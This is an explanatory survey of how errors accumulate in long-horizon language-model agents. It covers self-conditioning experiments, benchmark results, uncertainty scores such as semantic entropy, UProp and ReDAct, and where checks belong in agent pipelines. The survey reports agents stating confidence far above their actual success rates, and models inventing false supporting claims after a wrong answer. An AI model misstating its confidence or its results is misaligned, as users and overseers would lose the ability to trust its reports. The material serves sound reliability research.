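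The first assumption is a constant error rate. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 digest, a 32-character code derived from a text, through 196 dependent tool calls. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them in the right order and carry four numbers from one call to the next. With 99% accuracy per step, the formula predicts that 14% of runs will succeed. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a digest (62%) got it right, which implies an accuracy of about 99.75% per step.

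The 62% success rate excludes 71 runs that never produced a digest because the model looped, the model stopped early, or the researchers abandoned the run during development. If all of these count as failures, the success rate is 20%. Nearly half of the 71 stopped within the first 24 calls. Seven of the longer runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the procedure's 64 rounds, and no successful run did. A constant risk of error wouldn't produce such clusters, so a single value of p describes this agent poorly, even though its average performance was better than the pessimistic forecast.

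Errors may not be independent across steps, and dependence can lengthen or shorten the horizon. Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry no risk of error and the other half carry a 2% risk at each step. The average risk is 1%, but after 69 steps 62% of the tasks are still free of errors, compared with 50% if every task had the average risk. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reports a hint of this pattern in models that kept a simple ledger for 400 steps. Of 20 runs with Qwen3-32B, five failed within 25 steps and six never failed, while only two of the 20 runs with the smaller Qwen3-8B did either. The difference was not statistically significant after the study's strictest correction for multiple comparisons. Dependence shortens the horizon instead if an error raises the risk of later ones.

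The last assumption, that there is no recovery, matters most to LeCun's conclusion. Suppose an agent's work goes from right to wrong with probability e at each step, and from wrong back to right with probability r. The probability that the work is right after n steps is then:

r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)^n

With e = 1% and r = 10%, the success rate levels off at 91% instead of falling toward zero as the task gets longer. If r is only 1%, it levels off at 50%. The formula counts a task as successful if the work is right at the end, even if it was wrong earlier. This is reasonable for a spreadsheet, which the agent can correct, but not for an email it has already sent.

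Recovery also depends on whether something exposes the mistake. The survey by Chen and colleagues reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. An agent whose code fails a test may therefore have a fairly high r, while the calendar agent that assumed Eastern time would have an r close to zero until a missed call revealed the error.

LeCun's argument therefore holds only for an agent that never recovers from its errors, and it doesn't include an estimate of how soon such an agent will fail.

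### Early evidence that one error leads to another

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed that a wrong answer could lead a model to make false claims it would otherwise have rejected. The paper used three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, another whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third whether a list of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before doing any of the work the question required. They then had to continue from that answer because it was already in the context.

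In one case, GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factorisation. It answered "no" when asked in a new session whether 13 was a factor of 9677. Overall, ChatGPT identified 67% of the false claims it had made to justify wrong answers, and GPT-4 identified 87%, so most of these claims did not come from missing knowledge. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because most claims in this check were false and a model inclined to answer "no" would have scored well.

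Telling the models to think step by step removed all the errors on the senator questions and many of those on the other questions. When a model still failed, it usually made the same kind of false claim, because a mistake early in the reasoning led to others later. Both models are now old, and newer ones commonly reason before they answer. The experiment is still useful because it separates the knowledge a model has from what it will write after a mistake.

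### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues studied the effect over many turns. They wanted to measure execution, meaning how well a model carries out a plan, separately from its knowledge and its ability to plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and replied with the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the right replies are 88 and then 57. The model needed no outside facts because the dictionary stayed in the context, and no plan of its own because each turn supplied the next word to look up.

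The main experiment used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99%, this would have taken 69 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge that a larger model might have stored.

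To find out whether the error rate was rising, the researchers had to avoid counting the same mistake repeatedly. If a model wrongly reports 60 instead of 57 and then correctly adds 10, its new total of 70 is wrong only because of the earlier mistake. They counted that step as correct when measuring turn accuracy, which covers only the latest update. Turn accuracy also fell as the task went on, so the models were making new mistakes more often, not just carrying old ones forward.

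The models were nearly perfect at looking up a number when they had no total to keep, and at adding two numbers they had just received. When they received numbers directly and only had to keep a total, their accuracy fell slowly. Combining the lookup with the running total caused the larger decline.

Two explanations remained. The longer context could have made the task harder whatever it contained, or the models could have been responding to the mistakes in it. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose how many would be wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier reply is correct, any decline since the first turn must come from length. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong replies rises, length can't explain the difference, because the histories are equally long.

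Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even after a correct history, and it fell further with each increase in the share of errors in the history. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer. Very large ones, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy also fell as errors in the history increased.

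A likely reason is that pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text in the way it began. This lets the model pick up a task from a few good examples in the text. But wrong sums in the history also serve as examples, so the most probable continuation may be another wrong sum. Making the model larger probably wouldn't fix this by itself, because larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context.

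### What thinking changes

When Qwen3 models ran in thinking mode, writing out their reasoning before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get answers right instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn may have been a fairly fresh start.

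When the researchers read the reasoning, they found that the models did not refer to their previous answers. A model that ignores its previous total can produce the right one only by adding up all the numbers again. That was possible here because the dictionary and all the earlier words were still in the context. An agent often can't redo its work this way. If its notes contain "Eastern time" but no longer contain the phone number, it can't work out the time zone again.

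Gemma3 models still became less accurate as the errors in their history increased, even when prompted to reason step by step. Their training differed from that of the Qwen3 thinking models, and their earlier reasoning stayed in the context, so the comparison doesn't show which of the proposed reasons is right. Limiting a model's view to its most recent turns also reduced self-conditioning, while asking it to check its previous total helped only partly.

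In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) trained small models with reinforcement learning and then placed wrong answers in their context. Ordinary training did little to protect the models from these errors. When the wrong answers appeared as the model's own, training with wrong answers in the prompts raised accuracy by 43% over ordinary training. So if reinforcement learning does protect a model, the protection probably depends on what the model is trained on.

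The MD5 experiment makes deleting old reasoning look less promising as a general explanation. When Pai and Xian removed gpt-oss-120b's reasoning between tool calls, its success rate collapsed. Moving the same text into the visible reply didn't help, and the model usually failed within 12 to 24 calls. In the running-sum task, each turn is complete when the model reports a total, whereas each round of the MD5 procedure takes three calls and the model has to remember which one it has reached. Deleting old reasoning may therefore remove errors in the running-sum task but make the model lose its place in the MD5 procedure.

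Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn while getting at least 80% of the totals right. With thinking, GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 additions. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not add more than six. Newer versions of these models exist, but the results show how long a mechanical task can run before LeCun's exponential decline becomes noticeable.

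### Later tests of self-conditioning

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, applied the same idea to a single long answer. The model had to replace every letter in a DNA sequence with its partner, A with T and C with G. Each correct letter depends only on the input, so they could change earlier letters in its answer without changing what the later ones should be. They made some correct letters wrong and some wrong letters correct, then had the model produce a later letter again.

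Errors anywhere in the answer so far affected whether the next letter was correct, and the overall share of errors mattered about twice as much as the share among the last ten letters. Adding errors lowered accuracy more than removing them raised it. The researchers also estimated statistically, without varying length directly, that length separately lowered the probability of a correct letter by 0.43, with 95% of that drop coming within the first 67 letters.

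Amit and colleagues also report that when 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. This figure is weaker evidence because it comes from unaltered answers, where harder inputs would produce errors both early and late. The scoring also compared items by position, so one missing letter could make many later items count as wrong.

Other studies have planted a wrong answer to the same question the model must answer next. In the main experiments by Nam and colleagues, the chat history showed the model answering wrongly up to five times, with the user repeating the question after each wrong answer. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became less accurate, by an average of 37% on problems about shapes and 36% on coding problems. The accuracy of small open models fell by 10% to 42% after one planted mistake and by 24% to 62% after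 five.

These losses may have a different cause from those in the running-sum task. A model that sees the same question again, like an agent retrying a failed command, can repeat the planted answer. In one test, when small models answered wrongly after ten planted mistakes, they repeated those mistakes at least 75% of the time. The running sum resembles an agent working through a list. Each turn has a new correct answer, so copying an earlier answer can't explain the decline.

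Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models one or two failed attempts at a problem and told them to check these before writing a new solution. Some of the models were from the Qwen3 family, which had not shown self-conditioning, so the results qualify the claim that thinking removes the problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 13 fairly hard problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest.

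| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |

Across four sets of contest problems, GPT-5 lost at most about six points and Gemini 3 Pro at most about four. The stronger models were more robust, although each set had only 10 to 21 problems. Most of the drafts came from other models, so the experiment shows the effect of having wrong work in the context, not specifically the effect of a model's own wrong work.

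In the number puzzle Game of 24, Cheng and colleagues found that a model's solutions were closer in structure to a wrong draft when the model had seen the draft than when it hadn't. This result and those of Sinha and colleagues may both hold because a thinking model can ignore old totals and start again, but instructions to examine a failed solution put that solution into its new reasoning. An agent that revises its own plan or code is in the same situation as a model told to examine a failed solution.

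A wrong value can also persist without causing new mistakes. In Serval's ledger task, Qwen3-8B had to write a running count of the records it had processed. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one count in the model's history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. Each later count was one more than the last, so the model made no further errors by the turn-accuracy measure of Sinha and colleagues. The calendar agent's three later bookings for Reyes followed the same pattern.

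### Errors in conversations and longer projects

In ordinary use, an agent's first mistake is often a guess rather than an error planted by an experimenter. According to Nam and colleagues, Laban and colleagues (2025) gave models the details of a task over several turns. The models often failed to notice that something was missing and answered too early. These wrong answers could still lower the accuracy of the final answer, even after the models had received every detail. An agent that would have succeeded with the full instructions at the start may therefore fail if it guesses before they arrive.

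*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on data analysis projects in which later requests depend on earlier results. The 68 tasks contain 2,225 requests. An agent might have to change a filter, try a different cutoff for one question only, or return to its scores from before a penalty was added. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average accuracy, 48.45%. Across the models, average accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a task and the last.

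That fall doesn't measure accumulated error alone, because later requests also tend to be harder. Accuracy was lower when a request drew on more earlier results or asked the agent to restore an old version of the analysis. The researchers therefore used a coding agent to classify the failures, and people checked a sample of its labels. The share of failures related to the length of the project, rather than to ordinary mistakes in coding, planning or reasoning, ranged from 52% for GPT-5.4 to 69% for Kimi-K2.6.

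The largest group of these was "cascade errors", in which the agent handled the current request correctly but used a wrong result from an earlier one. Failures to recall information were less common. The agents also took fewer steps per request as a project went on, about four fewer by the end, which may have made them less likely to find earlier mistakes.

Xu and colleagues then cleared the variables and results in the agent's coding environment once during each task, but kept the conversation. Compared with a run without a reset, the agent did slightly better on tasks where it had done badly and much worse on tasks where it had done well. This fits the idea that a reset removes both faulty and useful results. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers grouped the tasks by their scores in the run without a reset. Tasks chosen for low or high scores in one run tend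 to score closer to the average in any second run.

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine business over a long period. Some runs broke down after an agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and the agents rarely recovered. These breakdowns showed no clear relation to when the context window filled up.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning by reading failed runs from three agent benchmarks and counting cases in which an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They judged that the share of failures that resembled self-conditioning was about 20% in GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These figures are rough because an agent can repeat a mistake for other reasons, such as having no better idea.

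The same number of steps can also be harder in some kinds of task than in others. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs in web, operating-system, database and robot-like tasks. An agent that reliably moved one block could fail completely when a task required three moves in sequence, while web agents could cope with a similar number of steps. The researchers measure a task's length by the fewest actions that could complete it, so a short task doesn't count as long just because an agent tries it 50 times. As tasks grew longer, planning and memory failures became dominant, so a builder who looks only for accumulated errors will miss other causes of failure.

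### A procedure for testing an agent

To find out which of these effects occur in an agent, a builder needs tasks in which a program can check every step. The builder should record whether each result is right and whether it follows correctly from the agent's previous result. Without the second check, a single wrong value that the agent carries forward looks like a long series of new errors.

The first measurement is single-step accuracy. The builder gives the agent a fresh context and the correct state of the work, then asks for one step. These steps should come from early, middle and late parts of real tasks, to show whether late steps are harder even without earlier errors. Confirming an error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence requires about 3,000 independent steps without a mistake. Steps from the same run are not independent, so a few very long runs provide weaker evidence than many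 separate ones.

Next, the builder runs whole tasks and measures accuracy at each step, as the share of runs with no earlier error that get the step right. The overall success rate can't replace this measure, because success falls with task length even if the error rate per step is constant, as Serval points out. A rising error rate also needs careful interpretation. In the ledger task, Qwen3-8B's error rate in spotting repeated records rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. But misses did not increase for records that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier. The late errors were missed repeats of much older records and new records wrongly reported as repeats.

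The last measurement compares how the agent performs after clean and faulty histories. The builder stops a set of runs before a chosen step, perhaps the fiftieth, and makes two versions of each history. One has no mistakes, and the other has the same length and format but includes planted mistakes, preferably ones the agent has made in other runs. Most of these mistakes should leave the correct next step unchanged, as in the DNA task, so that a wrong answer is a new error rather than an old value carried forward. In a separate test, the builder can plant one wrong value that later steps use and record whether the agent ever corrects it.

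If the history in a test includes the agent saving a file with the wrong total, the builder must decide whether the actual file also contains that total. If it does, the test shows whether the agent builds on a consistent mistake; if the file is correct, it shows whether the agent notices the conflict. The software should also keep or delete old reasoning exactly as it will in normal use, since that choice made a large difference in the MD5 task. Adding irrelevant text is a poor way to test the effect of length, because it can distract the model. When Serval inserted such text before every step, the counter that had made no errors failed in all 20 runs.

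| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Single steps are often wrong in a fresh context | The model can't do the step reliably, or lacks information it needs |
| Accuracy is the same at every position, and success is close to p^n | Ordinary errors are adding up without much recovery |
| Success is well above p^n | The agent repairs some errors, or the errors are concentrated in a few tasks |
| Late steps are less accurate even in a fresh context | The later parts of the task are harder |
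| Accuracy falls at late positions after a clean history, but not in a fresh context | The length or content of the context is causing trouble |
| Accuracy at the same position is lower after a faulty history | The earlier errors are causing new ones |
| Results stay wrong, but each follows correctly from the last | The agent is carrying a wrong value forward |

More than one of these can apply. Suppose an agent gets 99% of late steps right in a fresh context, 97% at step 50 after a history with no errors, and 85% at step 50 after a history in which a tenth of the steps were wrong. The long context lowers accuracy by two percentage points, and the errors lower it by another twelve. Shortening the history would help this agent little unless it also removed the faulty steps.

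## Deciding when an agent should act, check, ask or hand over

The tests described so far need a program that can supply the right answer at every step, which an agent at work doesn't have. Before each action, the harness has to estimate how likely the action is to be wrong, then allow it, look something up, ask the user, or pass the decision to a stronger model or a person.

### Estimating uncertainty at one step

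The cheapest estimate comes from token probabilities, which the model computes anyway. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, compare several ways of turning them into one score for an action of L tokens:

sequence score = −Σ log p(token i | everything before it)

perplexity score = sequence score / L

A third score, mean token entropy, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. All three scores are low when the model strongly favours one wording. But *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) points out that token probabilities mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about how to phrase it. If a model gives 40% to "Eastern", 25% to "New York time" and 15% to "ET", each wording looks doubtful, but all three mean the same thing and together have 80% of the probability.

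Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, avoids this by grouping answers by meaning. The model answers the same question several times. A second, smaller model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the simple version in *HalluScan* (2026) is:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

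If six of ten answers mean Eastern time, three mean Mountain time and one is "I don't know", the entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten meant Eastern time, however they were worded, and 2.30 if each meant something different.

A harness can also ask the model how confident it is, but agents tend to overstate their confidence. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, report agents that predicted 77% success and achieved 22%. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks stated an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, their average confidence had fallen to 65%, still about twice the success rate.

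Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration by telling the model to look for bugs in the work. They also found that estimates made before an attempt tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though not always significantly. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests a reason: an agent that has already committed to an action is inclined to justify it.

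Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding an agent when its confidence matches the outcome. The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. That would help a harness decide whether to give the agent a task, but would help less with decisions during the task.

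No single measure is best everywhere. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared the approaches on whole trajectories, using five models and four sets of tool-use tasks. Agreement among repeated trajectories was often the best predictor of success, and the model's own assessment was usually the best of the measures that needed little compute. For single actions in a simulated household, Piatrashyn and colleagues found that all three token scores beat semantic entropy. Their agent had to copy its action from a list of allowed commands, so differences in wording probably mattered little and grouping by meaning, as semantic entropy does, helped less.

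### Confidence in a step that follows from a mistake

The calendar agent based its second booking for Reyes on the note with the wrong time zone. Ten samples would all give 15:00, so the semantic entropy is zero. The token probabilities are close to 1, and the agent would probably state high confidence. These measures show how sure the model is of a step given its context, so they miss this mistake, which is in the context.

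*PropUQ-MAS* (2026) describes the same problem in systems of several agents, where a later output can look confident on its own but be unreliable because of what came before it. Semantic entropy has a related limit. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the method would not catch a model's consistent mistakes.

Combining the scores of all the steps helps only if the result preserves the early doubt. Suppose the agent is 50% sure of the time zone and then 99% sure of each of four bookings that depend on it. The last step's score is 99%, and the average of all five is 89%. Multiplying them gives 48%, which is about right, since the bookings are all correct or all wrong depending on the first guess. Bouchard and Chauhan found that token-probability scores were highly sensitive to how the turns were combined. Multiplication isn't a general solution, though. *Uncertainty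 Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that errors across steps are correlated, so even well-calibrated scores for each step are a poor guide to whether the whole trajectory will succeed.

### UProp: adding the uncertainty of earlier decisions

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty of a decision into two parts. Intrinsic uncertainty is what remains when we take all the earlier decisions as given, and the single-step measures estimate this part. Extrinsic uncertainty is inherited, and exists because the earlier decisions could have gone differently. For decision y_t in a task x:

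H(y_t | x) = H(y_t | y₁ … y_t₋₁, x) + Σ I(y_t ; y_i | y_i₊₁ … y_t₋₁, x)

H is entropy, and the sum runs over all earlier decisions y_i. Each I is a mutual information, the amount by which learning y_i reduces the uncertainty about y_t, given the decisions between them.

Suppose the calendar agent chooses Eastern time in half of its runs and Mountain time in the other half, and always books the matching hour in London. Once it has chosen a time zone, the booking is certain, so the intrinsic uncertainty is 0. Before that, 15:00 and 17:00 are equally likely, so the entropy is log 2, or 0.69, all of it inherited from the choice of time zone.

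Calculating mutual information directly would require following every combination of decisions, which means a million paths for six steps with ten options each. Duan and colleagues instead use pointwise mutual information, which involves only the earlier decision the agent took. It compares the later decision's probability after that choice with its probability across all the choices the agent might have made. In the example, a booking at 15:00 has probability 1 after "Eastern" and 0.5 overall, which gives log(1/0.5), again 0.69.

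To collect the data, the harness samples ten candidate decisions at each step, picks one at random and carries it out, continuing until the agent finishes. It runs the task ten times this way, so a six-step task takes 600 sampled decisions and 60 executed actions.

This still doesn't show what would have followed the candidates that the harness rejected. Duan and colleagues assume that similar decisions lead to similar consequences, so that they can estimate the inherited part from the candidates at the earlier step:

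inherited uncertainty from that step ≈ −log Σ K(d_n)

Here d_n is the difference between candidate n and the decision the harness carried out, and K is a bell-shaped weight that is largest when the difference is zero. The less the candidates resembled each other, the higher the estimate. UProp adds the two kinds of uncertainty at each step, corrects for the number of steps, and averages over the ten runs. It measures differences by comparing text, so it treats two commands that do the same thing in different words as different, a problem semantic entropy was designed to avoid.

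Duan and colleagues tested UProp with five models, including GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3, on tasks in a Linux operating system and on questions that required several Wikipedia searches. They measured how often a randomly chosen failure got a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success, where chance is 50%. On the Linux tasks, UProp averaged 77.1%, the best single-step measure, averaged over steps, reached 74.8%, and semantic entropy reached 73.8%. On StrategyQA, one of the question sets, the figures were 62.8%, 59.3% and 57.4%. UProp's improvement was modest, and it was not the best measure for every model.

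Removing the inherited part lowered the Linux scores by 4.4 to 6.7 points, depending on the model. Inherited uncertainty made up most of the total after the first few steps, partly because the formula adds a term for every earlier decision.

UProp can miss a guess when all ten candidates agree on it. The inherited estimate is then at its lowest, and Duan and colleagues state that such a decision adds no uncertainty to later ones. If Reyes's New York phone number leads every sample to Eastern time, UProp will not flag the bookings. It will not flag them in later sessions either, because the time zone then comes from a note and is no longer a decision the harness can resample. UProp also needs ten complete runs, which is practical in a test environment but not when the actions send real invitations.

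### ReDAct: handing a step to a larger model

Piatrashyn and colleagues use a simpler uncertainty score, but they use it to decide which of two models chooses the agent's action. In ReDAct, a small, cheap model reasons about each step and proposes an action. If the action's uncertainty score is above a threshold, a large model reads the history, reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead.

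ReDAct scores the agent's action rather than its written reasoning, because scores over the action better separated bad steps from good ones in a test. ReDAct ran the small model Qwen3-80B on 100 tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated household, and had GPT-5.2 label each of the 2,411 steps as sensible or not. Mean token entropy over the action was higher for a random bad step than for a random good one 71% of the time, compared with 60% for entropy over the reasoning.

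Piatrashyn and colleagues used the same 100 runs to set the threshold. They chose a budget of five large-model calls per task, or 500 in all. They then tried each observed score as a threshold and chose the one that would have handed over closest to 500 steps, roughly the most uncertain fifth. In use, the average was 3.6 calls per task. The calibration runs had not included the large model, whose decisions in use changed the situations that the small model met afterwards.

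On 400 new ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3-80B with GPT-5.2 as the large model and perplexity as the score succeeded 80.8% of the time, compared with 78.3% for GPT-5.2 alone. The combination made 1,447 calls to GPT-5.2, about 15% of the 9,898 made when GPT-5.2 worked alone. It cost about $16, compared with $45 for GPT-5.2 alone and $9 for Qwen3-80B alone.

However, handing over steps at random did nearly as well, with 77.0% success from 1,487 calls. The standard errors are between one and three points, so much of the benefit may come from using the better model occasionally, regardless of when. In MiniGrid, where an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, the small model alone succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with 93.0% with random handovers to GPT-5.2 and 95.0% with handovers based on perplexity. GPT-5.2 alone reached 99.0%, so the 15% result doesn't hold for every task.

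In ALFWorld, most handovers came late, because the small model grew more uncertain as it went further down a wrong path. A late handover does more harm after the agent has sent a wrong invitation than in a simulated kitchen, where the agent can try another cupboard.

A larger model can have skills that a smaller one lacks, but it is no better at guessing where Reyes lives. If the missing fact is not in the context or in anything the agent can search, the agent has to ask someone.

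### Setting a threshold from costs

ReDAct's threshold comes from a budget for calls. A builder who knows roughly what mistakes cost can derive one from that instead. Let p be the probability that the agent's guess is right, E the cost of an error and Q the cost of a question. Acting costs (1 − p)E on average. Asking costs Q, if the user reliably knows the answer. The agent should act only if:

(1 − p)E < Q, or p > 1 − Q/E

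This rule has the same form as the scoring rule for abstention, with real costs in place of penalty points. Suppose a call at the wrong hour costs the consultant £200 and a question costs her £10 in time and delay. The agent should then act without asking only if its confidence is above 1 − 10/200, or 95%. At 50% confidence, guessing would cost £100 on average, so the agent should ask.

It may be better to check first. If searching old emails costs £1 and finds the time zone 40% of the time, searching and then asking only if the search fails costs an average of £1 + 0.6 × £10, or £7. That is less than the £10 cost of asking straight away, and it raises the confidence the agent needs to act on a guess to 96.5%.

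The cost of an error should include the later decisions that depend on it. If the agent saves its guess and three more bookings go wrong at £200 each, E is £800 and the threshold rises to 99.1%. A guess acceptable for a single appointment may therefore be too risky to save.

A builder can't use the agent's stated confidence directly as p. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* concludes that such scores are useful for ranking cases but are not probabilities until someone recalibrates them. A builder can do this by grouping logged decisions by score and checking how many in each group were right. If the agent was right in 170 of 200 decisions where it stated at least 95%, then p for that group is about 85%. Guessing would then cost £30 on average, so the agent should search and ask even when it sounds sure. High thresholds also need a lot of evidence. To support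 96.5% at the usual 95% confidence level, a group needs about 85 independent decisions with no errors.

*PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's own uncertainty from randomness in the environment, such as an action that fails 20% of the time no matter who chooses it. Asking the user can't remove this randomness, so the agent needs a plan that allows for failure.

### Choosing what to find out

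A threshold can prompt an agent to gather information, but the agent still has to work out which information it lacks. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven sets of real experimental results. In each of ten rounds, the model chose a few experiments, such as combinations of a solvent, a ligand and a temperature, and received the results before choosing again. A good searcher uses some of its experiments to test the options it knows least about.

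The models did not do this well. They mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, but the strength of the stated intention did not correlate with how new or rare their choices were. They kept choosing combinations close to those already in their context, which Akke and colleagues call "context-stickiness". Explicitly telling them to explore made no difference. On average, no setup beat the best statistical search method, even when the models had knowledge of the chemistry.

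The models also overreacted to results. A rational agent can't predict the direction of its own updates, because if it expected the next result to raise its estimate, it would have raised the estimate already. Akke and colleagues used another language model to read the reasoning and estimate how strongly each model favoured each option. After new data, the models tended to lower their support for strongly favoured options and raise it for weakly favoured ones, by more than the data justified. The first batch of results changed their beliefs about three times as much as later batches, so a few noisy measurements displaced most of what the models had believed before.

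Giving the models a statistical tool that estimated the uncertainty of each option moved their choices about halfway towards those of methods that seek out uncertain options. When Akke and colleagues also removed the past results from the context, so that the models could learn from the data only through the tool, the models' choices moved further towards uncertain options. The tool may account for some of this shift, since it recommends candidates, but the choices also became more consistent with the models' stated intention to explore. The models' overall scores did not clearly improve, perhaps because local search works well on some of the datasets.

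These were searches with small budgets, so the result may not carry over to office work. Still, it is a reason to doubt that telling an agent to "check anything you are unsure about" is enough. A harness could instead list the values an action needs, with the source of each, and make the agent look up or ask for any value that has no source.

### Where to place the checks

The agent also has to check at the right time. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted errors in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A Researcher extracted figures from company filings, an Analyst calculated changes and ratios, a Writer turned these into prose, and a Reviewer checked that the report was consistent. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text.

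Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors across 140 questions, directly after the Researcher's stage. They changed amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In one example, they changed a cost at Boeing from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The Analyst then calculated a rise of 8.3%, the Writer attributed it to supply chain problems, and the Reviewer approved the analysis. They tried two ways of detecting the errors after each stage. One used GPT-4o without sources, and the other used a program that compared the numbers with the correct ones.

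| Output checked | GPT-4o, no sources | Number matching |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

More than half of GPT-4o's decline came at the first handover, where a figure that a checker could look up became part of a calculation. Some of the decline may be harmless, because some errors counted as missed may no longer have been there to find. In a second pipeline, which had no checks, only 60.7% of the planted errors were still in the final report.

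In that second pipeline, Singh and Pawar compared number matching after every handover with number matching only at the end. With a check at every handover, 16.2% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% with only the end check. The comparison can't support their conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, because the checks between stages passed corrections to the next agent, while the end check could correct nothing. An end check that sent the report back for repair might have done much better.

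They also argue that nearly 90% of errors are unrecoverable by the last handover, because the third check caught only 10.7%. But the first two checks had already run. In the first experiment, which had no such checks, number matching still found 67.1% of the errors in the final text.

The better evidence for checking early is that the first check caught 75.4% of the errors and all three together caught 76.9%. This result still depends on the design, because Singh and Pawar planted every error before the first check. Only a later check could have caught any new mistake by the Analyst.

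Only one of the 266 interventions was a false alarm. The number of reports free of planted errors rose from 28 to 96 out of 140. In 87 of the interventions, though, the next agent removed the wrong figure without replacing it with the right one. Singh and Pawar suggest inserting the correct value directly into the next agent's context. The checking program had the right answers to compare against, so a builder would need a reliable source of correct values to expect similar results.

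Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors mostly weakened as answers passed from one agent to the next. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. They scored each answer for hallucination from 0 to 1, using reference facts and a language model's judgement. In three-agent chains the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Of the claims they traced from one agent to the next, 35.2% were corrected, 19.4% weakened, 21.3% preserved as errors and 7.3% made worse.

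Part of that fall reflects which models they used. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3, which had the highest score, always came first in these chains, and that LLaMA-3-70B, which had the lowest, always came third. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, chains ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. Both scores are still below the 0.418 of a single-agent answer, so later agents seem to have removed some errors. But they also removed correct material, deleting 11.4% of the claims and wrongly "correcting" another 3.8%, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

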